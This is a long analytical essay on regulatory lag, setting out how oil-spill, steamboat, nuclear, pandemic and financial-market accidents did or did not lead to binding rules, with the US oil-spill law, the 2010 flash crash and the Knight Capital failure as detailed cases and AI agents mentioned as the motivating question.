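# Why regulation of powerful technologies usually follows harm, and what kind of harm it takes

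## How the timing of regulation is described and measured

Governments regulate most dangerous technologies only after those technologies have hurt people. Steamboats, medicines and oil tankers were all used for years under loose rules or none, and stricter rules came after an accident, a scandal or a long build-up of damage. Scholars of regulation mostly agree on this pattern, but they disagree about what kind of harm it takes before a legislature, an agency or a group of states acting by treaty imposes duties on a technology's makers and users that courts or inspectors can enforce. The question now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human supervision.

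*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in *Natural Resources and Environment*, describes the familiar American pattern in which a disaster leads to a statute. Contamination at Love Canal, in New York State, led to the Superfund law on toxic waste; the gas leak at Bhopal, in India, led to a US law on the public's right to know about hazardous chemicals; and the grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez led to the Oil Pollution Act. But Love Canal was a slow poisoning that residents took years to notice, Bhopal killed people on another continent, and the Exxon Valdez fouled a thinly populated coast. If "harm" covers all of these, it is too broad a term to explain much about when regulation happens.

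### Kinds of harm

A *contained loss* is limited harm that stops by itself or that someone stops, and that people can count and trace to a cause. For example, on 23 June 1989 the tanker World Prodigy struck a reef off Newport, Rhode Island, and spilled 290,000 gallons of heating oil. The figure comes from *30 Years Ago*, a chronology by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

*Diffuse harm* is spread so thinly over many people or years that no single victim or moment represents it. Smoke from coal-fired power stations, for example, shortens lives across whole regions, but no doctor can identify the particular deaths it caused.

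In a *cascading failure*, one part of a connected system fails and makes other parts fail in turn. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) recounts how a sequence of equipment malfunctions, design problems and workers' errors led to part of the reactor core melting at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

A *catastrophe* is a single event that causes many deaths or very large losses and is visible to everyone at once. One example is the toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal on 3 December 1984. According to Kahn, over 2,000 people had died by the time the leak was sealed.

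The categories overlap because "cascading failure" describes a mechanism and the others describe a result. A cascade can end in catastrophe or cause almost no harm. In the cascade at Three Mile Island, nobody died and very little radioactivity left the site.

Harm can also change from one kind to another. In 1969 the barge Florida ran aground in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts, and spilled 158,000 gallons of fuel oil. The visible oil was gone within a few weeks, so the spill looked like a contained loss. But the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution happened to have earlier measurements of the bay, and its scientists could show that oil and its effects were still there ten years later. Without those measurements, the diffuse harm would probably have gone unrecorded. At Love Canal, the harm was diffuse from the start. Industry had dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there in the 1940s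 and 1950s, and residents complained of illness through the 1970s. The harm became a news event with a specific date only when the state's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978.

### Events, windows and regulators

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 as part of a theory of how problems, proposals and politics come together. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1997 by requiring that the harm fall, or threaten to fall, on a definable place or community. He also wrote of "potential" focusing events, since nobody can tell beforehand which events will hold attention.

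The definition excludes some events that lead to legislation. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) tested the COVID-19 pandemic against it and found a poor fit, because the disease arrived over weeks, spread everywhere, and was known to health officials before the public had heard much about it. The US Congress still passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, although DeLeo and colleagues add that those laws paid for relief and did little to prevent the next pandemic.

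A *policy window* is a short period in which a law or rule that opponents had blocked can pass. It tends to close as the public and the press lose interest. A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Three Mile Island is the standard example.

A *standing regulator* is a public body that already has legal power over a sector when the event happens and can make rules without a new statute. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, used its own authority to stop issuing construction permits until it had studied the accident. Eight months after the accident, the House of Representatives voted 254 to 135 against imposing a six-month halt by law. Anyone who looked only at the legislature would conclude that the near miss had not led to a halt, although the regulator had already imposed one.

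### Levels of response

That vote is one reason to distrust the phrase "the government responded". From least to most binding, the possible responses are an inquiry, a voluntary commitment, an agency rule, a statute and a treaty. An inquiry establishes what happened. A voluntary commitment is a promise that its maker can drop. An agency rule binds an industry under powers the legislature has already granted, while a statute can create new powers and duties. A treaty binds states to one another.

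The response to the Exxon Valdez spill shows how much the level matters. Within about two months, the secretary of transportation and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had a report for the president. Skinner and Reilly (1989), *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, urged officials to learn their own contingency plans and called for long-term studies of the damage. The government had responded by then, but tanker owners had no new duties. The company's published statements about its spill prevention efforts belong on the second level at best. Binding duties came in August 1990 with the U.S. Congress' *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990). It made whoever was responsible for a spill liable for the cost of removing the oil and for many kinds of damages, from lost fishing income to lost tax revenue, up to limits that did not apply in cases of gross negligence.

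A government need not reach the levels in order. Here the statute came before the agency rule because Congress used the Act to order the rule, giving the department in charge of the Coast Guard twelve months to issue safety requirements for larger tankers that still lacked double hulls.

A more binding response is also not always a stricter one. A treaty-level response was possible in 1990 through 1984 amendments to two international conventions on oil-spill compensation. President Bush wanted the Senate to approve them and regretted that the Act did not put them into effect, according to his signing statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The senators negotiating the final text had unanimously opposed them. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the senators thought the treaties' liability limits were too low and feared that the treaties would displace tougher federal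 and state laws. The response therefore stopped at a statute partly because the statute's supporters wanted strict rules.

### Where the clock starts: oil-spill liability in the United States

*Regulatory lag* is the time from a stated starting point to a binding rule. The starting point may be a first warning, a first harm or a triggering event, and the choice can change the measured lag by decades. The oil-spill law is a good example because its dates are well documented.

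On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground and spilled 29 million gallons of crude oil, which soiled the coasts of Britain and France. On 28 January 1969 an offshore well blew out in the Santa Barbara Channel. The oil reached Californian beaches, and television covered the spill. The next year Congress passed a law that made spillers liable for cleanup costs, up to $14 million for a ship. The United States still had no single scheme to compensate everyone who suffered losses from a spill.

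Jones (1989), in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, recounts years of attempts in Congress to pass an oil spill liability law. Walter Jones chaired the House committee on merchant shipping and sponsored many of the bills, so his account leans towards the House. The administration sent Congress a comprehensive bill on 3 July 1975, and it died in October 1976 after a second House committee took no action. Two months later the tanker Argo Merchant grounded near Nantucket and spilled an estimated 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed a new bill in September 1977 by 322 to 59. The Senate passed a different one in October 1978, but the session ended ten days later, too soon to reconcile the two.

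Much the same thing happened over the following decade. By 1989 the House had passed a bill in five Congresses and the Senate in two. The chief obstacle was pre-emption, the question of whether a federal scheme should override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds. The House bills would have overridden these to varying degrees, while the Senate's 1986 bill would have left them in place. Large spills did not settle the dispute, even though the tanker Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978 and the Ixtoc I well leaked at least 125 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico over nine months from June 1979. The Love Canal disaster hindered oil legislation by turning Congress's attention to toxic waste, and negotiators dropped the oil provisions from the Superfund law in 1980.

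The law was proposed in 1975, but according to Jones's chronology, the first bill never got out of the House and the two chambers had no rival texts until 1978. Histories of the law usually say that the chambers were deadlocked from 1975, which is slightly inaccurate if Jones is right.

Jones introduced H.R. 1465, the latest version of his bill, in the House on 16 March 1989. Eight days later, the Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. The main federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million that June, and Exxon had by then spent over $200 million on its own cleanup.

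The Senate passed its bill on 4 August. On 8 November the House voted 279 to 143 to leave state liability laws standing, conceding the point that had blocked the earlier bills. It passed the whole bill the next day, 375 to 5. The House was more divided than that margin suggests. Kahn's list of the votes includes an amendment to lift the liability ceiling for spills caused by ordinary negligence, which passed 213 to 207 on the first day, and a nearly identical one that failed 197 to 185 on the second.

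Then the bill stalled again. In June, Crow (1990) reported in an oil trade press column, *Watching Washington: Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, that little had happened since negotiators began to reconcile the two texts, and suggested that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push them to agree. The negotiators agreed that summer, and the final text passed the Senate 99 to 0 on 2 August and the House 360 to 0 on 3 August. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990.

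The measured delay also depends on which end date is used. The Act became law in 1990, but it required owners to retire existing single-hulled tankers in stages, the oldest first. The last of these could not operate after 1 January 2010, though ships with a double bottom or double sides had until 2015. The delay is therefore much shorter if it is measured to the law's passage than if it is measured to the removal of the dangerous ships.

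| Starting point | Lag to the Act (18 August 1990) | Lag to the end of single hulls (1 January 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon, 18 March 1967 | 23 years 5 months | 42 years 9 months |
| Santa Barbara, 28 January 1969 | 21 years 7 months | 40 years 11 months |
| First comprehensive bill, 3 July 1975 | 15 years 1 month | 34 years 6 months |
| Exxon Valdez, 24 March 1989 | 17 months | 20 years 9 months |

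All of these figures are correct, but they measure different intervals. The fifteen years run from the drafting of a proposal to its adoption, and the seventeen months run from a very large spill on an American coast to action by Congress. The second figure assumes that this spill alone prompted Congress to act. NOAA (2015) reports that three more vessels spilled oil in US waters within 24 hours in June 1989, and that other accidents added some 8 million gallons over the following year. If the count starts with the Mega Borg, the tanker that burned off Galveston in June 1990, the lag is about two months.

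Counting from a trigger can also mislead because historians pick the trigger after they know the law passed. The Argo Merchant spill was not much smaller than the Exxon Valdez spill, but it has no measured lag because the bill that followed it failed. Averages based only on enacted laws leave out harms that never led to a rule, so they make institutions look quicker than they are.

There are five competing views of when regulation comes, and the oil case gives some support to more than one of them. The first is that institutions act only after a visible catastrophe, and the seventeen-month figure is consistent with this. The second is that contained losses are enough where an existing regulator already has the power to respond. The third is that diffuse harm goes unregulated until scientists have proved its cause and industry has a substitute ready. The fourth is that events only prompt the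 passage of laws that somebody had already prepared, which is consistent with a bill having reached the House eight days before the spill. The fifth is that institutions can act before harm occurs, and that they choose to wait when they don't.

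## The view that only a visible catastrophe moves institutions

The Exxon Valdez spill ended a dispute in Congress that earlier spills, including a much larger one, had not settled. People who hold the catastrophe view think regulation usually happens this way. They argue that governments tolerate a dangerous technology as long as its victims die one at a time or out of sight, and impose binding duties only after a large event that everyone sees at the same time.

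### Why ordinary harm is not enough

The argument starts with who gains and who loses from a safety rule. A rule on tanker hulls costs a few shipowners a lot of money each, while millions of coastal residents each gain a little. The shipowners can afford lobbyists and can follow every clause of a bill. A resident's gain is hardly worth the time it takes to read about the law, let alone campaign for it. The economist Mancur Olson called a scattered, unorganised group like the residents a "latent group". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the legal scholar John Coffee applies the term to investors, who he says usually lose to smaller, better-funded groups in contests over financial law.

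Officials who act early also get little credit. If prevention works, the harm never appears and the money looks wasted. After the threat of H1N1 influenza passed, for example, parliaments criticised their governments for overreacting.

A disaster makes a risk vivid, which the size of the risk alone does not do. *The Economics of Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1996) stresses how people spread information about catastrophes and suggests that their responses may not be rational. A disaster also makes the risk easier to learn about, because residents who would never have opened a report on tanker design see the oil on the evening news.

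A visible catastrophe also gives people someone to blame. A wrecked ship has an owner and a captain, whereas it is hard to blame any one company for smoke that comes from many chimneys. Companies therefore try to shift the blame after an accident. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lists some of the explanations that circulated after well-known accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill was blamed on an act of God, a drunken captain, or government interference. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor.

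Opposing regulation then becomes harder. A legislator who votes against tanker safety rules a month after a spill has to explain the vote to people who have seen the oil on the beaches. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* points out that a disaster damages the reputation of every firm in the industry, including those not involved, and firms that fear for their reputation may accept rules they would otherwise fight. Coffee adds that a crisis brings out "political entrepreneurs", people willing to take on the work and expense of organising the latent group.

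The last step in the argument is that public concern fades. Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed, although conditions are usually far worse then than when the public takes an interest. Dramatic events then alarm the public and make it enthusiastic about solving the problem. In the later stages, as the political scientist Matthew Cahn summarises them, people realise what a solution would cost and their support softens, intense interest declines, and the issue passes into a "twilight realm" of occasional attention. Reformers therefore have to get their law passed while the public is still enthusiastic, or wait for another disaster.

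Fading attention can even undo a law that has passed. Coffee (2018) argues that legislators reform finance after a crash and retreat as the memory weakens. He calls this pattern a "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it to the South Sea Bubble, a British share crash of 1720. In his judgement, many of the reforms in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that followed the 2008 crisis, had not been implemented or had been partly repealed by 2018. But he did not find the same retreat in Europe after that crisis, so fading attention cannot be the whole explanation.

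Reformers may have to start quickly, but the policies they start can keep growing after public fear fades. Americans' sense of danger from terrorism peaked right after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and declined over the following decade, but federal spending against terrorism, at home and abroad, rose from $16 billion in 2001 to $260 billion in 2008.

A direct test gave less support to the claim that disasters change legislators' minds. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* examined how House members voted on risk bills after five famous accidents, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. On average, members were less likely to vote for the bills tied to those accidents. This counts against the simple view that frightened legislators rush to approve such bills. It doesn't refute the catastrophe view, because a disaster may bring bolder bills to the floor, and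 bolder bills lose votes.

### Why the same shock works in one field and not in another

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. The damage from the Exxon Valdez was easy to see, and public outrage over it ended what he counts as a fourteen-year deadlock. The effects of Three Mile Island were intangible, and its political results were less concrete.

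In his 2005 lecture, Birkland says that attention to a disaster depends on five things: media coverage, the damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many participants join the debate, and their attitude towards existing policy. The death toll is only part of one of these factors. He finds that the model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, and his history of earthquake policy, mostly in California, helps explain why.

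| Earthquake | What followed, according to Birkland |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1906 | Denial by the city's promoters; scientists founded the Seismological Society of America |
| Santa Barbara, 1925 | More denial, but local recognition that building codes had to allow for earthquakes |
| Long Beach, 1933 | The Field Act on school buildings and the Riley Act, both in 1933 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | State laws on building near faults (1972), on hospitals (1973) and on a Seismic Safety Commission (1975) |
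| Mexico City, 1985 | Two Californian laws in 1986, one of them on buildings that house essential services |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | A bond issue in 1990 to strengthen public buildings |
| Northridge, 1994 | A programme to strengthen or replace hospitals |

No safety law followed the San Francisco earthquake, by far the deadliest of those in California, yet the state passed two laws after the Mexico City earthquake, which did its damage in another country. By then, more people in California knew what to ask for. Structural engineering had become a discipline of its own between the 1930s and the 1960s. Engineers and seismologists had their own societies, and by the 1970s they had allies such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, who helped keep Congress's attention on the subject. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977.

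As far as Birkland could tell, Hurricane Andrew, which devastated southern Dade County, Florida, in 1992, was the only hurricane to influence state policy as much as the earthquakes did. Florida tightened its building code and its enforcement, and set up a fund to cover catastrophic insurance losses. A national programme on wind damage came only in 2004. One reason he gives for the difference is that hurricanes come with a warning, so people can prepare or leave, and they dread the next storm less than an earthquake that nobody can predict. Large earthquakes had also struck the same region repeatedly, while hurricane damage was scattered. And engineers can make a building safer against earthquakes, while protection against hurricanes relies on limiting where people may build, which is generally unpopular.

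When witnesses told Congress about earthquakes in general, rather than a particular one, they talked mainly about the national programme to reduce earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. Birkland's article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) argues more broadly that after an event some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it, and that the outcome varies with how the people already active in the field have organised themselves.

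Pairing laws with earthquakes does not prove that the laws would have failed without them. Still, the comparison with hurricanes is hard to reconcile with the argument that disasters lead to laws by angering voters. In his lecture, Birkland describes all policy on natural disasters as "policy without publics", meaning that technical experts push for it with little public pressure. In California, earthquakes seem to have led to laws mainly by giving an organised profession the chance to push for them.

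### Steamboats: three laws in thirty-three years

American steamboats were one of the first technologies whose safety the federal government tried to regulate. Unlike natural hazards, they had manufacturers to resist the rules. Owners competed on speed, and boiler explosions, collisions and fires were common.

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at once, moments after it left a landing near Cincinnati. Reports listed about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers as dead or missing. National newspapers printed graphic accounts, and some people began to ask whether steamboats were worth having. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act that year, in part because of the outcry over this and other accidents.

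The Act of 1838 required steamboats to be inspected before carrying passengers and barred inspectors from having a financial interest in building them. It left almost everything else open. Inspectors had to make sure that hulls were sound and that boilers and engines were safe, but the Act did not define "sound" or "safe", so one inspector might approve a boat that another had refused. Boats had to carry "suitable" lifeboats, but the Act did not specify how many. Federal district judges, who knew no more about steam engines than Congress did, chose the inspectors, and most people who did understand the engines had money in the business.

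Fourteen years later, on 28 July 1852, the Henry Clay caught fire while racing another steamboat down the Hudson towards New York. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. The second Steamboat Act became law on 30 August, thirty-three days after the fire and almost eleven months before the ship's officers stood trial for manslaughter.

The new Act supplied the details the old one lacked. It listed the materials builders could use for boilers. Inspectors had to give boilers a hydrostatic test, filling them with water under pressure to see whether they held, and the Act set out how to check safety valves and fusible plugs, which melt when a boiler overheats. Pilots and engineers needed licences for the first time. Passenger boats everywhere had to carry fixed numbers of lifeboats, life preservers and fire extinguishers.

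The contents of the Act suggest that much of the bill was older than the fire, which weakens what looks like the best evidence for the catastrophe view, the thirty-three days between the fire and the Act. Legislators do not usually produce a technical code for boilers and a licensing system in a month. Most of the code also dealt with boiler explosions, whereas the Henry Clay was destroyed by fire. Racing, which had put the ship in danger, remained legal as long as the crew did not tamper with the safety equipment or exceed the maximum boiler pressure. The rules on lifeboats and extinguishers fit the Henry Clay better, and Congress may have added or tightened them after the fire. Most likely the fire sped up an existing bill, as deaths from a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide sped up a drug bill in 1938.

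The Act of 1852 made steamboats safer, but it left enforcement to local officials and created no central body to supervise them. On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis, killing over 1,700 people in what is still the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, far more than it could safely hold. Most were Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. One of the boilers had a poor repair that broke the rules of 1852, and lax and corrupt officials had let the boat sail.

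Congress responded in 1871 with a third Act, which set up the Steamboat Inspection Service. Federal inspectors now had to meet uniform qualifications and regularly inspect every boat's hull, boilers and lifesaving equipment. They could limit the number of passengers, license masters as well as engineers and pilots, and investigate accidents. The service could make safety rules itself, so the United States now had a standing regulator for steamboats. Its duties later passed to the Coast Guard.

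A law followed each disaster, which supports the catastrophe view, but the size of the disaster does not explain the speed of the response. Congress acted within about a month when some seventy people died on the Hudson, and took nearly six years when more than 1,700 died in the Sultana disaster on the Mississippi. The Sultana competed for public attention with the end of the Civil War and President Lincoln's assassination less than two weeks earlier. Its operators had also broken existing rules, so Congress had to build an agency to enforce them, which was harder to legislate than another list of requirements.

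The sequence also shows that a law passed because of a catastrophe may not be a good one. Birkland describes a modern case in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, although the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had worked reasonably well. Federal attention then shifted from natural hazards to terrorism, and from limiting damage beforehand to responding afterwards. The results became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The Bush administration had already dropped a programme that helped communities reduce disaster damage, so the attacks were not the only cause. But the pressure to "do something" gave officials no reason to check whether the attacks had revealed the problem they were fixing.

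### Chernobyl: two treaties in five months

A treaty is the hardest response to obtain because it needs the consent of states that may be rivals. Chernobyl is the best example of a catastrophe that produced one quickly. On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded and released large amounts of radioactive material, which the wind carried as far as Germany and Scandinavia. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in the first phase.

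Soviet leaders at first told other countries nothing. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation, and the Soviet leaders admitted that an accident had happened only after Sweden pressed them. Even then they played it down, and they did not give a full account until 25 August, at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

States agreed two binding conventions within about five months of the Chernobyl explosion. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other covers assistance after an accident. The Soviet Union's silence had shown governments whose citizens were worried about the safety of their milk that there was no binding duty to warn.

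Without the IAEA, the conventions would probably have taken years. States spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though that was a much larger text. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new forum in the middle of the Cold War. The agency's staff also had nuclear expertise and experience of drafting treaties, a combination few other bodies could offer. Other forums were less suitable because the Soviet Union did not belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a veto could paralyse the UN Security Council, and the UN's disaster relief office dealt with humanitarian aid.

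The London policy institute Chatham House credits the Chernobyl disaster with forcing through two conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. If so, Chernobyl is evidence that a catastrophe can remove a political obstacle, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe gets a dangerous technology under control. Both conventions cover what states owe one another after an accident, and neither sets standards for building or running a reactor. Plant operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants, but that was a voluntary commitment, modelled on a body that the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island.

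### Fukushima and Covid-19: catastrophes without strong treaties

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami more than fourteen metres high, which struck the Fukushima nuclear plant. About 100,000 people had to leave the area. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, the same as Chernobyl. Public support for nuclear power fell around the world, and some countries cut their nuclear output for a time. The international response, however, was a non-binding action plan.

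Differences between the two accidents make this less puzzling. Radiation from Fukushima killed few people, if any, and model-based estimates put eventual cancer deaths at perhaps 130 worldwide. Chernobyl had also already led to a duty to warn other countries. The first catastrophe in a field may lead to the rules that are easiest to agree on, leaving only harder questions after the next one, such as who may inspect another country's reactors. But this explanation goes beyond the catastrophe view, because it depends on which rules were missing rather than on how shocking the accident was.

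Covid-19 is a harder case. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Every country faced the danger, and every government knew that infections would cross its borders. Yet governments acted separately. China tried to eliminate the virus with strict controls on movement, Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, and countries competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, but it had no power to make states comply.

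Talks on a pandemic treaty lasted more than three years before the World Health Assembly, in which the World Health Organization's member states vote, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The agreement has no means of enforcement. Chatham House writes that important guidance is missing or non-binding, including on fair access to vaccines and long-term funding to prepare for pandemics. It attributes the wider failure partly to the WHO's weakness and partly to disputes over where the virus came from and which experts to believe. Governments that could blame one another had less reason to admit that they were all vulnerable.

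DeLeo and colleagues found that Covid-19 fit the definition of a focusing event poorly, so supporters of the catastrophe view could reasonably exclude it on definitional grounds. But a theory about the political power of catastrophes covers much less than its supporters usually claim if it excludes one that killed at least 7 million people.

### What it costs to say that catastrophe is necessary but not sufficient

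A better defence holds that catastrophe is necessary for strong regulation but not sufficient. Organised opponents win unless a disaster gives reformers a chance, which they may still waste. Fukushima, Covid-19, the San Francisco earthquake and the hurricanes before Andrew are then no longer counterexamples. Chatham House takes roughly this position on international rules for AI. It expects that only a significant disruption will break the present deadlock, and it warns that a crisis guarantees nothing by itself.

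As a result, the view no longer explains most of what it was meant to explain. If some catastrophes lead to binding rules and others do not, something else must explain the difference. For Chernobyl it was partly the IAEA, for the Californian earthquakes it was a profession that had its proposals ready, and for the Henry Clay it was probably a bill that somebody had already written. Each of these factors belongs to a rival explanation. A person who knew only that a catastrophe had happened could not predict whether a law would follow in a month, in six years or never.

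The weaker version, that regulation never comes without a catastrophe, is also easier to refute in one respect. One clear counterexample is enough, whereas the claim that catastrophes tend to produce regulation can survive many exceptions. Whether a case is a counterexample depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The fire on the Henry Clay killed about seventy people, roughly half the toll of the Moselle and a small fraction of the Sultana's. If that is enough, and if an earthquake in Mexico can count as the catastrophe behind a law in California, then almost any accident that makes the news will qualify, and the claim becomes only that regulation follows bad news. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning of many deaths or very large losses, then binding action after smaller harm counts against the view. A strong candidate for such a case is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's halt on new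 reactor permits after Three Mile Island, where nobody died.

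## The view that contained losses are enough where a regulator already exists

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could halt reactor permits after Three Mile Island without a vote in Congress, because issuing them was already its job. People who hold this view generalise from such cases, and think a contained loss is enough to prompt action where a regulator already exists. They think catastrophes matter mainly where no public body has the power to act, since it takes a large shock to make a legislature create that power.

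Finance is the obvious place to test this, because its regulators have broad powers and its accidents are frequent and well recorded.

### Why a small loss can be enough

Exchanges log the price and time of every trade, so a firm that has had an accident usually knows by evening how much it has lost. After the Buzzards Bay oil spill, by contrast, scientists needed years of measurements to show that the damage had lasted. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a blog essay by meelod that compares trading failures with the risks of AI agents, calls markets "unusually measurable" and concedes that harm in other fields can be slow and hard to price.

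The victims of a trading accident are also better organised than the coastal residents harmed by an oil spill. Many are brokers, fund managers and exchanges, which have lawyers and trade associations and deal regularly with the regulator. They have reason to fear one another's mistakes, since one firm's faulty program can distort the prices at which all the others trade. As a result, many firms want a new rule, though the industry would normally resist one.

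Finally, the regulator can act without a new statute, so the House and Senate don't have to reconcile separate bills, as they had to for the oil-spill law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises stock markets and brokers, writes binding rules under a 1934 law. It publishes a proposal, collects comments and votes. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulatory body, can also write rules that bind their members once the SEC approves them.

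### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices slid from the morning of 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. By 2.42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was down about 3.9 per cent. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, gave the Senate these figures two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. Procter & Gamble's shares fell by about 36 per cent at one point. Another company's shares opened and closed above $40 but traded at a penny in between.

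That afternoon the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from those before the plunge. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press report, puts the number at more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price had to bear the loss, because a 50 per cent fall was too small for the trade to be cancelled.

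The crash was much harder to explain than the damage was to count, because investigators had to work through more than 17 million trades from a single hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash and their full report on 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

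Within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges and FINRA had filed proposals to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too fast. The SEC (2010) approved them on 10 June, 35 days after the crash and before the full report came out. If a share's price changed by 10 per cent or more within five minutes, every American exchange now had to stop trading it for five minutes, so that buyers could return and a sensible price could form. Halts for the whole market already existed, but the Dow's fall of 9.16 per cent at its lowest point was too small to trigger them.

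The new rules were modest. They ran as a pilot until December and covered only companies in the S&P 500 index. They left out exchange-traded funds, baskets of securities that trade like a single share, although Schapiro had told the Senate that these funds made up about 70 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades. It was September before the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to some of these funds and to the thousand companies in a broader index.

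*Policy Shock*, a book that compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes a range of reactions, starting with cosmetic measures that hide inaction. The trading pauses went further because they bound every exchange, but they dealt with the symptom. Schapiro had also asked whether fast-trading firms should have a duty to keep buying when prices fall. When the SEC (2010) listed its market reforms that November, its staff were still considering further steps.

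The crash is weaker evidence for the contained-loss view than the SEC's 35-day response suggests. It came less than two years after the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress was rewriting financial law and no regulator wanted to look slow. In a calmer period, the SEC might have taken longer to respond to the same twenty-minute crash.

### The Market Access Rule was older than the crash

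The SEC (2010) proposed its Market Access Rule on 13 January 2010, almost four months before the flash crash, and adopted it on 3 November, six months after the crash. The proposal was therefore not a response to the crash.

Customers normally trade on an exchange through a broker, which can check their orders first. The rule dealt with brokers that lent customers the identifier exchanges use to recognise the broker, and let them send orders straight to the market with no check. Schapiro compared this to handing the car keys to a friend who has no licence. Traders called the practice "naked" access, and the SEC cited an estimate that it made up 38 per cent of daily share trading in the United States.

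Under the new rule, a broker had to run automatic checks before any order reached an exchange. The checks had to block orders that looked like mistakes or exceeded credit or capital limits. The broker had to keep control of the checks, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

In its final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC illustrated the danger with a trading program that could send 1,000 orders a second. If the program malfunctioned and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders. At 300 shares an order and $20 a share, the orders would total $720 million.

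The same document cites the flash crash as an example of how quickly prices can move, but the crash hadn't demonstrated this particular danger. Schapiro told the Senate that investigators had so far found no evidence that a mistyped order had caused it. The SEC had already proposed the rule, and the sixty-day public comment period had ended about six weeks before the crash. The crash may have made the commissioners more determined, but they later adopted the rule substantially as proposed.

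The SEC justified the rule by citing the growth of high-speed trading and trading errors that already happened "with some regularity". This supports the contained-loss view better than a response to the crash would have, because it means a series of small errors was enough. It also fits the view that institutions can act before serious harm. The industry hardly resisted, and nearly all of the 47 comment letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim, though several asked for changes.

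Even so, brokers did not have to comply until 14 July 2011, eighteen months after the proposal. A further extension gave them until 30 November to introduce the checks on credit and capital limits and to meet all the rule's requirements on bonds and similar securities (Federal Register, 2011).

### Knight Capital

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a large American broker, had almost exactly the kind of accident the SEC had described. According to the SEC (2013), Knight sent customers' orders to the market through a program called a router. In 2005 its programmers moved a section of code, which broke a function the firm no longer meant to use, but they didn't remove the function. In late July 2012 Knight made a mistake installing new code. When the market opened on 1 August, some incoming orders triggered the old function, and the router kept sending more orders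 to the market because it no longer registered when it had filled an incoming order.

In 45 minutes the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. That rate, roughly 1,500 a second, was about 50% higher than in the SEC's example, and it lasted more than twenty times as long. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, one of its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. The firm survived on emergency financing and soon lost its independence, as meelod recounts.

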